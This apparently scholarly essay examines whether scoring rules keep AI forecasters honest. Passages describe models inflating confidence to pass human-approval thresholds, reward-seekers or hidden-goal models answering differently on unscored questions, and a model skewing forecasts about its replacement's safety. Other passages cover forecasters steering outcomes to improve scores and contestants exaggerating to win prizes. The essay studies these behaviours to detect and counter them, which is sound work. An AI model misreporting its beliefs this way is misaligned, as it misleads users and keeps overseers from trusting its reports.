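These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The forecaster must know the test in advance and be free to randomize. The tester must accept any theory of how outcomes arise, and must never, or almost never, fail a true expert, even in a world where nobody could predict much. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A Nonmanipulable Test* mentions work by others on a test that would take a great deal of computing to cheat.

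That last assumption explains why tournament results still have value despite the theorems. Nobody can guarantee a good Brier score without knowledge, so Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that one should test experts by Brier score, not by calibration alone. But a fixed passing mark can fail a true expert. If each day's weather were an independent coin toss, a forecaster who knew this would score 0.25 and fail a test that required 0.15 or lower.

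Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids having to choose a passing mark, because they all face the same difficulty. *Comparative Testing of Experts* shows that a simple test can always identify which of two experts is informed, within a fixed time and without asking for contingent predictions. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* derives a test based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. Metaculus's head-to-head score uses the same kind of ratio.

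The economists Feinberg and Stewart proposed another comparison, which checks calibration on each combination of forecasts. Suppose the concealing forecaster always says 50% while a rival says 90% or 10%. It rains on 90% of the days when the rival says 90%, so 50% was a poor forecast for those days. The check shows that better information was available but not whether the concealing forecaster had it, and an observer would rate that forecaster as uninformed. Comparison therefore restores much of the evidence about skill but adds almost none about honesty.

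### Dishonesty that a record can expose

A good record still limits how dishonest a forecaster can have been on the questions it covers. If the skilled strategic systems among the four types distort so heavily that they do no better than unskilled ones, they have a 0.05 chance of a good record. A good record then raises the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.89. This should reassure an observer who was worried about a system that lies about everything.

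Even moderate distortion substantially worsens a system's score if it is constant. A system with well-calibrated credences that shifted every report by 20 percentage points would worsen its Brier score by 0.04, about twice the 0.021 improvement that Turtel and colleagues got by training their model on the Brier score. Few systems could lose that much and stay near the top of a leaderboard.

Users can also use a record to correct a constant distortion without knowing its cause. Foster and Hart propose replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same probability. If events that a system puts at 30% have happened 10% of the time, a user would read its next 30% as 10%. They prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. The method works equally well whether the system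 is mistaken or dishonest. It does not help with a forecaster that gives 50% for everything, because it cannot separate questions that all have the same forecast.

Acting on calibrated forecasts is also fairly safe, even if the forecaster is strategic. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that someone who makes the best decision for each stated probability will have no regret in the long run, meaning that they could not have done better by always responding to a given forecast differently. They may still have done much worse than they would have with more informative forecasts. If a user can bet $1 at even odds on either answer to each question, hearing 50% every time lets them expect only to break even, whereas honest reports of 90% and 10% would be worth 80 cents per question.

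Observers can look for distortion where they suspect an outside stake. Suppose a system forecasts 100 events that would benefit its developer, its forecasts average 60%, and 45 of the events happen. If the events are independent, the gap is about three standard deviations, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. If the system is well calibrated on everything else, general overconfidence is unlikely too. The developer's interest is then a plausible explanation, although one-sided training data could have led the system to sincere but mistaken forecasts.

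Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that nobody can trust an agent whose record they cannot independently verify. In their benchmark, each agent publishes a coded version of its forecasts on a public blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts there afterwards. This protects against dishonesty about the record, because neither an agent nor its owner can change old forecasts or leave out bad ones. It also makes every check described above more reliable, but it can't establish that the forecasts were honest when the agent made them.

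Occasional distortion is much harder to find than constant distortion. A system that shifts its reports by 20 points on one question in ten adds only 0.004 to its average Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an average difference of 0.02 between an agent and the market takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that detecting half that difference takes about four times as many. If the same scaling holds, detecting a difference of 0.004 would take nearly 9,000 forecasts, about thirty times the number of questions FutureEval scored in spring 2026.

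## Whether a proper scoring rule binds a model that has goals of its own

The proof that honesty earns the best expected score assumes a forecaster that wants only a good score. Whether an AI system fits that description depends partly on how its developers use the score. They can use it as a training reward, which changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more common, whether or not the model wants the reward. They can also offer a finished model an incentive for scoring well, such as money, some other promised benefit or the reputation that a good record brings, but this can influence the model only if it values what is offered.

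### Training rewards accuracy, not honesty

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models by reinforcement learning. A model answered each question eight times, reasoning its way to a probability each time. The training program scored each forecast against the outcome, then adjusted the model to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

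Training on a proper scoring rule never compares a model's reports with its credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in events of a certain kind, and such events happen 80% of the time. Reports of 80% will score better on average than reports of 60%, so training will make them more common. The model's credence may rise along with its reports, or the model may learn to add 20 points to its credence before it answers. Both changes would improve the score by the same amount, but the second would make the model less honest as well as more accurate.

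*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a proper score to train language models to state their confidence in their answers. It defines the target as the true probability that the answer is right, because stating that probability gives the best expected score. The proof about honest reporting uses the forecaster's credence instead of the true probability, because a forecaster that chooses its own report has no better estimate to use.

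*AlphaBet* separates two ways a trained forecaster can fall short. It has an "information gap" if it missed available evidence, and a "reporting gap" if its report differs from the best forecast its evidence supports. Despite its name, a reporting gap can arise without dishonesty, when a forecaster reasons badly from good evidence and sincerely reports the result.

### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

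If a proper score determined a model's reporting behavior, it shouldn't matter much which proper score the developers chose. Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five strictly proper rules tests this directly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with deadlines 7 to 90 days away, and gave it summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Each version of the model then answered the 965 test questions five times.

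Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, the team used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the reported probability. The other two rules come from the beta family: Beta(2,8) is most sensitive to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
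|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |

All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the original, but the smaller differences among the five are less certain. When the team repeated the Brier and logarithmic training three times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the table. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, although one of the three was about as poorly calibrated as the Brier-trained models.

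The model trained on Beta(8,8) stands out more clearly, with a calibration error about twice that of most of the others. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest report has the best expected score, but its advantage over a dishonest one can be very small. Under Beta(8,8), the expected penalty for a small departure from a credence of 10% is roughly 1/1,300 of the penalty for the same departure from 50%. A model trained on this score therefore gets almost no guidance on whether to say 5% or 10%. That may explain the Beta(8,8) model's poor calibration, though the team ran this version only once.

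A user therefore cannot tell how a model's reports relate to the outcomes, let alone to its credences, just from knowing that developers trained it on a proper score. The team did not try to measure the model's credences.

### A proper score can still train exaggeration

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model answers only twice, once with 70% and once with 90%. The 90% answer will usually get the better Brier score, but when it does worse, the gap is much larger, so on average training favors the accurate answer. But small choices in the training program can reverse this incentive.

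Turtel and colleagues adapted their training method from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Standard GRPO adds a step, dividing each answer's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With two answers, the better one then gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 90% answer scores better seven times in ten, so training with this step favors it.

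*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a general derivation of this bias toward overconfidence, mainly for the logarithmic score, and finds that the bias becomes more extreme when the model is already very overconfident. Without the division, the training signal stays approximately unbiased. Turtel and colleagues left the division out to preserve the incentive that a proper score creates.

A model trained with the standard version might report 90% while its credence stayed at 70%, even if it had no goal that exaggerating would serve. Its developers could still truthfully say that they had rewarded it with a strictly proper score.

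### Different motives can earn the same reward

Even if training produces a model whose reports match its credences on every training question, it still matters why they match. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that models that behave very similarly in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on the motives behind their behavior.

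One forecasting model might report its credences because training gave it a general disposition to do so. Another might want a high reward and report its credences because that is the best way to get one. A model with a long-term goal might do the same because it expects developers to deploy only models that score well. The post also describes "kludges", which are collections of habits that happen to earn high rewards. For a forecasting model, these might include staying close to the market price and avoiding 0% and 100%.

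These models would have the same training record but might answer differently when nobody was going to score the question. The model disposed to honesty would still report its credence. The reward-seeker might say whatever it thought a reader would rate highly, while the model with a long-term goal would say whatever served that goal. The model that relies on habits would probably keep answering as it did in training, which might or might not be honest on an unfamiliar kind of question.

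Nobody can yet say which of these motives training tends to produce. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, gives one reason to expect reward-seekers more often than models with hidden long-term goals. A model with such a goal has to work out that scoring well serves it, and that extra reasoning might fade away because it is of no use in training. *Fitness-Seekers* offers this as a consideration, not a proof, and adds that reward-seekers are far from certain to arise. But wanting approval on unscored questions is enough to make a forecaster dishonest, even without a hidden long-term goal.

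### How far an outside stake moves a report

Scoring every question doesn't remove the problem if the forecaster also has an outside stake, meaning that it gains something from being believed apart from its score. Suppose its gain is proportional to its report. As before, let p be its credence and q its report. Misreporting costs it an expected (q − p)² in Brier score, and being believed is worth kq, where k measures the size of the stake in the same units as the score. The forecaster chooses q to maximize

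kq − (q − p)²

The slope of this expression is k − 2(q − p), which is zero when

q = p + k/2

The best report is therefore k/2 above the credence, unless that would exceed 100%. The shift lowers the forecaster's expected score by (k/2)² = k²/4 and brings it k × k/2 = k²/2 from being believed, for a net gain of k²/4.

One of Turtel and colleagues' questions asked whether the Trump administration would announce before March 1, 2026 that it was ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. Suppose a system believes the probability is 50%, but has a goal that is better served the more likely people think the announcement is. If k is 0.2, the system reports 60%. It expects this to worsen its Brier score by 0.01 and to gain it 0.02 from being believed.

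If a model's goals favor a higher forecast, a proper scoring rule may not keep its report honest. Consider a model that receives a Brier penalty but also gains k times the probability it reports. For any positive k, a model that believes the probability is below 1 does best by reporting a higher one, because a small enough shift adds less to its expected penalty than it gains. When k is 0.2, raising an honest report by one percentage point gains the model 0.002 and adds 0.0001 to its expected penalty, so the gain is twenty times the loss.

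Weighting the score more heavily reduces the shift. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this result, in which the shift is proportional to the weight on the stake divided by twice the weight on the score. If the forecaster cared ten times as much about its score, the shift in the tariff example would fall from 10 points to 1.

The size of the shift also depends on the scoring rule. Lovén and colleagues show that under the logarithmic score, the shift is roughly k × p(1 − p), so it shrinks as the credence p approaches 0 or 100%. A forecaster with a credence of 10% and a stake of k = 0.2, measured in whichever score applies, would report about 12% under the logarithmic score, 20% under the Brier score, and about 30% under Beta(8,8), which has weak penalties at low probabilities. All three rules are strictly proper, so without the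 stake the forecaster would report 10% under each.

### When a forecast has to reach a threshold

The gain from being believed often comes all at once, when a model's stated confidence passes a threshold. Lovén and colleagues study AI agents that must state their confidence before they act, such as a coding agent that says it is 92% confident in a change to a program. If the figure is high enough, the agent can proceed without human approval.

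Suppose a forecaster values reporting at least 70% as much as a 0.01 improvement in its Brier score. If its credence is 65%, reporting 70% worsens its expected score by only 0.05² = 0.0025, so it reports 70%. If its credence is 55%, reporting 70% would worsen its expected score by 0.15² = 0.0225, so it reports honestly. It reports exactly 70% whenever its credence is between 60% and 70%.

This pattern is easier to notice than a uniform shift, because the record would have a cluster of forecasts at 70% and none in the ten points below it. But a published forecast may have thousands of readers, each with a different threshold. The forecaster's gain could then rise smoothly with the probability it reports, and there would be no cluster.

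The forecaster doesn't need to do any of these calculations. Lovén and colleagues present their model as describing the incentives that training creates, not an agent's thoughts. If developers reward an AI system for both accurate confidence and independent action, inflated reports earn the most reward, and training can lead the system to give them. The team also ran an experiment with three families of language models, in which a program sampled several answers and kept the best. They reported strong support for all five of their hypotheses. Because the experimenters chose what counted as best, the experiment is evidence about how selection affects reports, not about whether language models have stakes of their own.

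### How many questions it takes to see the shift

An observer who suspects the 10-point shift in the tariff example can look for it as miscalibration. Suppose the system's credences are near 50% and well calibrated, so it reports about 60% for events that happen half the time. Over n independent questions, the share that happens has a standard error of about √(0.25/n). For the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors, the observer needs

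n = 4 × 0.25/0.1² = 100

Even then, chance will push the observed gap below two standard errors about half the time. Catching the shift four times in five would require about 200 questions. Here too, halving the shift quadruples the number of questions needed, as Lovén and colleagues find.

The observer must also know which questions to examine. If the 100 distorted forecasts are part of a record of 500, and the rest are honest and well calibrated, the average gap over the whole record is 2 points. That is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

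If a system has a stake in only 5 of its 500 questions and reports probabilities 10 points too high on those five, each distorted forecast adds an expected 0.01 to that question's Brier score. This worsens the average score by 5 × 0.01/500 = 0.0001. For comparison, Turtel and colleagues' 95% interval for how much Brier training improved their model, based on 965 questions, ran from 0.012 to 0.031, which is nearly 200 times as wide as this effect. Checking calibration on the five questions wouldn't help an observer detect the distortion either, because on average only half an event fewer would happen than the forecasts imply.

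Much larger lies can also go unnoticed if they are rare. With k = 1, the system would move each of the five reports by 50 points, for instance from 20% to 70%. This would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.25 on each of those questions, but its average over all 500 by only 0.0025. That is less than the 0.0047 gap between the best and worst of Turtel and colleagues' three repeated Brier training runs, which used the same data and reward. Anyone who relied on one of the five forecasts would be badly misled, even though the system's overall record was excellent.

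### Cancelling a stake that is known

An observer who can't detect the distortion may still be able to remove the reason for it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to do this when the expert's stake is known. In the paper's example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

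Suppose the mayor will book the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.05 Brier points to the forecaster. If he believes the chance is 30% but reports 40%, he loses 0.01 in expected score and gains 0.05 from the kickback, so a proper score alone doesn't keep him honest.

Boutilier's solution is what he calls a compensation rule. The mayor pays the forecaster according to a proper score but deducts 0.05 whenever she books the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's total depends only on his score and his best report is 30%. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from whichever decision follows. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she promises the deduction and lets the forecaster verify her decision afterwards.

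The forecaster may refuse to take part, since he would be paying a penalty for bookings that benefit him. He might also expect the mayor to book the hall if she has no forecast, so he could collect the kickback by staying silent. Boutilier therefore also requires that an honest forecast leave the forecaster at least as well off as his favorite decision would have. In this example, a flat fee of 0.30 is enough, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is never worse than 0.25 and the kickback is worth 0.05. Such fees become expensive if the forecaster's stake is large, so Boutilier recommends choosing forecasters whose interests are small or match the decision maker's.

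A developer could treat an AI system in the same way. If a system gains 0.2 times its report from being believed, deducting 0.2 times the report from its reward would restore the incentive to be honest. But if the system gains nothing from being believed and cares only about its reward, the deduction would lead it to shade every report down by 10 points.

### When the stake is uncertain

Boutilier also considers a decision maker who knows the expert's stake only roughly. Suppose she can place the expert's benefit from each decision and outcome within a range of width δ. If she always deducts the same point in each range, such as the middle, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. If her estimates are less consistent, he can gain up to 2δ.

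This also limits the size of the lie. Reporting a forecast that is d away from the credence worsens the expected Brier score by d². No expert would choose a report with d² greater than δ, so the shift can be at most √δ. If the mayor knows that the kickback is worth between 0.04 and 0.05, δ is 0.01 and the forecast can differ from the expert's credence by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points, she would have to narrow the range to a width of 0.0025.

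A decision maker may not lose much from such errors. A shift of up to 10 points can change the mayor's choice only if the forecaster's credence is within 10 points of her threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. If the wrong venue loses her $100 for each point between the credence and the threshold, she loses at most $1,000 on average. Boutilier suggests a scoring rule that penalizes misreports most heavily near thresholds where a wrong choice would be expensive.

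That protects the mayor, because the score's designer knows the mayor's threshold. It does much less for an AI forecaster's users, whose thresholds differ and who may only want to know what the system believes.

The subjects in which a forecaster has a stake are also harder to identify for an AI system than for a weather forecaster. An investigator can check who employs a human expert and what the expert owns, and can check the same things for an AI system's developer and operator. But there is no comparable record of the goals a model acquired in training, and its behavior in training is consistent with several sets of goals. The model might also have a stake in only a few subjects. For example, a model that preferred not to be replaced might have a stake in forecasts about its successor's safety, but none in forecasts about inflation or football. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter,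 because a strategic forecaster could also lie about its stakes.

A deduction also works only if the forecaster values what it loses. A fine can offset a kickback because both are money. A trained model with other goals may not value reward at all, in which case no deduction of reward, however large, would offset its incentive to misreport.

### Whether the model believes the score will count

A scoring rule gives a model that values its score an incentive to predict well only if the model expects to receive that score. Arun raises this condition in *Recursive forecasting*, for a method that elicits long-range forecasts by rewarding a model for predicting its own later forecasts. If the model thinks it is in an evaluation and nobody will train it on its accuracy, it has no incentive to predict well. It may instead give answers that look good on whatever measure it expects to be applied sooner.

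Arun adds that the method might work almost as well if the model believed developers would apply the reward only some of the time. The arithmetic supports this for a model with no outside stake. If the model thinks the score will count with probability s, misreporting lowers its expected reward by s(q − p)². This is a smaller loss than when the score always counts, but the best report is still q = p for any s above zero.

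With a stake, doubt has the same effect as making the stake larger. The forecaster now maximizes kq − s(q − p)², and its best report is

q = p + k/(2s)

If k is 0.2, the forecaster shifts its report by 10 points when it is sure the score will count, by 20 points when it thinks the chance of that is one half, and by 50 points when it thinks the chance is one in five.

Developers who score only one in five questions, chosen at random, can keep the expected reward the same by multiplying the reward for each scored question by five. Raising the reward does not help if the model doubts that developers will deliver it, because the model will also doubt the promise of a larger one.

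Models have reason to distrust an offer to pay them for honest forecasts, because developers routinely test them on invented situations and the offer could easily be another. Redwood Research discusses a similar difficulty with tests that offer a model real control over its own reward. Even if the offer is genuine, the model may well suspect that the developers will step in and train it to behave differently. Redwood Research says a reputation for honesty toward models might help but might not be enough. Arun likewise urges developers to build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

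Public tournaments make part of the promise easier to believe, since anyone can look up earlier seasons and see that the organizers scored the forecasts and paid the prizes. But the prizes go to the bots' developers, who then have a reason to want accurate forecasts. The prizes give the model a reason to be honest only if it cares what its developer wins.

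## When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

A forecaster that cares only about its score can still gain by misreporting if people act on its forecasts. If a newspaper's AI system predicts that a bank will probably fail, readers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call such forecasts performative. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being said. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect inflation by changing how consumers behave.

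### Honest reports as fixed points

An honest report states the forecaster's credence, but here the credence depends on the report. Suppose a forecaster knows that announcing a probability of q will make the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5q. (The formula is invented.) If it announces 20%, the probability becomes 40%, so the forecaster no longer believes its own figure once it has spoken. The only report that stays true after the announcement is the solution of

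q = 0.3 + 0.5q

which is q = 0.6. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty for performative forecasts.

The honest report doesn't get the best (lowest) Brier score. The expected score is still the event's own uncertainty, p(1 − p), plus the squared gap between the report and p, but p is now the probability after the announcement.

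| Report | Probability after the announcement | Uncertainty | Squared gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster gets its best score by claiming certainty about an event that then has an 80% chance of happening. The inaccuracy of this claim adds 0.04 to the forecaster's penalty, but the claim also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the penalty by 0.08. The usual proof that honesty is optimal assumes the uncertainty term is fixed, but here the forecaster can change it.

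The forecaster pushes events toward whichever extreme makes them easier to predict, because that improves its score, whether or not the event is desirable. If announcing a probability q made the event's probability 0.1 + 0.5q instead, the honest report would be 20%, with an expected score of 0.16. Its best report would be 0%, which would lower the probability to 10% and improve the expected score to 0.10.

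Some situations have several honest reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of a bank run is self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), although the difference would matter to depositors. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from reporting 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely under their formula.

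In other situations, no honest forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. In this simplified example, many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents what it predicts, while any forecast of 50% or less is followed by many cases.

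### How large the distortion can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. For any such rule and any honest report strictly between 0 and 100%, a forecast could influence events in a way that makes some other report score better. This can happen even if there is only one honest report and the event's probability always moves by less than the forecast does.

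They also show that such cases are typical. If the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a suitably broad range of possibilities, the best report is honest with probability zero, leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome completely. As with an outside stake, a small enough departure from honesty lowers the score by less than the forecaster gains, in this case by making the event more predictable.

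The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Let α be the most that the event's probability can move for each unit change in the report, which is 0.5 in the first example. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the team's bound implies that the best report q differs from the resulting probability by at most

α × |q − 0.5|

The gap between the report that scores best and the event's probability once that report is made is never more than α/2. In the first example, that limit is 25 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. If α were 0.1 and the honest report still 60%, the forecaster would score best by reporting about 61%, and the gap would be about one point. A forecaster with little influence over the outcome therefore has little reason to misreport.

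The logarithmic score limits the gap more tightly, to about 0.22α. In the first example, a forecaster scored this way would report about 82%, which would make the event about 71% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 questions with five possible outcomes, randomly generating how the forecast influenced the outcome. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10. Their random method often gave forecasts a lot of influence, so the result shows that large distortions are easy to produce in a toy model but doesn't show that they are common in practice.

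### Whether training would teach a model to do this

Even when a model could improve its score by influencing outcomes, whether it learns to do so depends on its training. Turtel and colleagues trained their models on events that had already happened, so no forecast could change an outcome and training could not reward influence directly. If a model were instead trained on live questions and its forecasts were published, reinforcement learning would strengthen any forecasts that scored well, including those that did so by changing the outcome.

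Hudson describes other ways the behavior could arise. A model might search possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies could favor models whose forecasts come true, whatever the reason. Even a model trained only on past events might learn to pursue good scores in general, and start using its influence once it knew that people were listening.

Some training methods lead toward honest reports instead. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the report to match the probability that the previous report produced, without rewarding the report's effect on that probability. In the first example, a forecaster that began at 50% would move to 55%, then to 57.5%, and approach 60%. The reports are certain to converge if the probability always moves by less than the report does, but not if the influence is stronger. In the Covid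 example, the forecasts would swing back and forth forever. When there are several honest answers, the one the procedure reaches depends on where it starts, and may not be a desirable one.

### Changing the scoring rule

If the designer of a scoring rule knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can make the distortion on yes-or-no questions as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the reported probability. At every probability, the added penalty for reporting less honestly is much larger than the gain from changing how likely the event is.

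This solution quickly becomes impractical. To keep the gap in the first example to 5 points, the rule must penalize a small error about five times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. To keep it to 1 point, the ratio must be about 4,000. A model trained on such a rule might predict poorly near 50%, where mistakes would carry almost no penalty. Every rule with a similarly tight guarantee provably has this imbalance. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small.

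Another approach is to score only the gap, not the event's uncertainty. In the first example, a report of 100% would then have an expected penalty of 0.04 and the honest report would have none. Boeken and colleagues prove that this restores the incentive to be honest whenever an honest forecast exists. But the scorer has to estimate the uncertainty, which takes at least two outcomes under the same forecast. A forecast applied to many similar towns might provide them, but a forecast of one election would not.

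### Forecasting each action separately

If a forecast changes an event only by changing what people do, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each action. In the Covid example, the forecaster could say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever the officials decide.

Boeken and colleagues show that for a forecast conditional on an action to be reliable, it must affect the outcome only through that action, and nothing else may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. If citizens read the forecasts and stayed at home on their own initiative, the forecasts would become unreliable, because they would no longer affect cases only through officials' decisions.

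A forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score by lying when its conditional forecasts determine which action someone takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Action A has a 50% chance of success, action B has a 25% chance, and a decision maker will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster gives A only a 20% chance and reports B honestly, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody can score the false forecast for A because A was never tried.

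Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that in a market where several experts forecast the effects of each action, a strict incentive for honesty requires every action to have some chance of being taken. The decision maker must also divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If she takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, a score on the second action is multiplied by ten. In the example, each forecast then contributes its full expected score to the total, so understating A by 30 points lowers the forecaster's expected total by 0.3² = 0.09.

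The decision maker must sometimes take an action she believes is worse. She can do this very rarely, but someone choosing between medical treatments may be unwilling to do it at all. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For instance, a company choosing between solar and wind power could ask for forecasts of next year's sunshine and wind speeds, which it can measure whichever plant it builds. This works only as well as sunshine and wind speeds predict each plant's profits.

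A decision maker who knows exactly what she wants can instead reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus to such a reward. In the example, suppose the forecaster receives 1 for success, 0 for failure, and a bonus of at most 0.2. Leading the decision maker to A is then worth at least 0.5 to the forecaster, while leading her to B is worth at most 0.45. The forecaster therefore does best by being honest about A, but to set the bonus, the decision maker must know roughly how far apart the options are.

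Hudson scores two or more forecasters against each other, so the decision maker doesn't have to choose at random or state its goals. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the decision maker toward a predictable action, because doing so helps its rivals equally. If one forecaster understates A's prospects, a rival can forecast A honestly, get the decision maker to choose it, and outscore the first. The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on this score reduced manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

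### Scoring forecasts that nobody acts on

A simpler way to remove influence is to keep a forecast secret until its question resolves. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rorke on AI systems that predict situations they cannot influence. In one such arrangement, a system would give its forecast before a random draw determines whether to publish it. Only unpublished forecasts would be scored, so the system would do best by reporting how likely the event would be if nobody heard the forecast.

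That probability may not be the one readers need. Suppose the event in the first example has a 50% chance if the forecaster says nothing, and publishing a 50% forecast raises the chance to 55%. The system would honestly report 50%, which is right for a world without the forecast but slightly too low for the world in which people read it. The arrangement also fails if the system can affect the draw, or if someone who sees the secret forecast acts on it.

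Short deadlines can also keep a forecast from changing the outcome, without secrecy. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid forecasting project that asked only about the near future, on the grounds that new public health measures would not have time to change the outcome.

### What influence does to a track record

A forecaster's influence on events can improve its record without any improvement in skill. Suppose it answers 100 independent questions like the first example. If it always reported 100%, 80 of the events would happen on average and its expected Brier score would be 0.20, compared with 60 events and a score of 0.24 if it reported honestly. A calibration check would reveal the exaggeration, since only about 80% of the events it called certain would happen, but a leaderboard based on the Brier score would rank it higher than if it had been honest.

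Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of this advantage. A rival that nobody listened to could report 80% on each question and expect a score of 0.16, because it would benefit from the more predictable events without exaggerating. The comparison helps less if the rival doesn't know how much influence the other forecaster has.

If people trusted a forecaster so completely that announcing any probability made it true, every report would be honest by the fixed-point standard, and the forecaster would pass even a calibration check. The forecaster could also earn a perfect Brier score and strong discrimination by giving some events 100% and others 0%, knowing only that people would believe it.

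Self-fulfilling forecasts probably don't inflate the records of today's AI forecasters much. Few people are likely to act on one bot's answer to a FutureEval question, and a benchmark entry can hardly affect the economic statistics and armed conflicts in ForecastBench. For the same reason, these records provide little evidence about how a system would report its forecasts if investors or governments relied on them.

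## How a record can be improved without better or more honest forecasts

Even without influence over events, forecasters can make their records look better by playing for a prize, answering easy questions, copying a market price or giving answers that nobody is likely to check. Some of these tactics involve misreporting and others are honest, but they all weaken the link between a good score and what the forecaster knows or believes.

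### Prizes for first place

Suppose ten forecasters answer a single question, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. All ten believe the event is 70% likely. If they all report 70%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 71% instead, it beats the other nine whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70%. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01² = 0.0001.

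The other nine can make the same calculation, so the reports won't settle at 71%. One stable outcome is for seven forecasters to report 100% and three to report 0%. Each forecaster then has a 10% chance of winning (0.7/7 for the seven and 0.3/3 for the three). Nobody gains by switching sides, and anyone who reported a figure in between would never win, because a forecaster at one of the extremes would always be closer to the outcome. The forecasters would appear to disagree sharply, although all ten have the same credence.

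*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about a proper score should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. A reader can still get calibrated probabilities by correcting for the exaggeration, but must know how much the forecaster wants to win.

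Some contestants have chosen their forecasts to improve their chances of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest also admitted to structuring the answers to win. An AI system's developer could easily do the same by adjusting the system's forecasts before submitting them.

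### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no element of chance, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, but there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a report could win. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same outcomes, which makes them equally good for the forecaster.

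Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. For one question and n forecasters, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)/n

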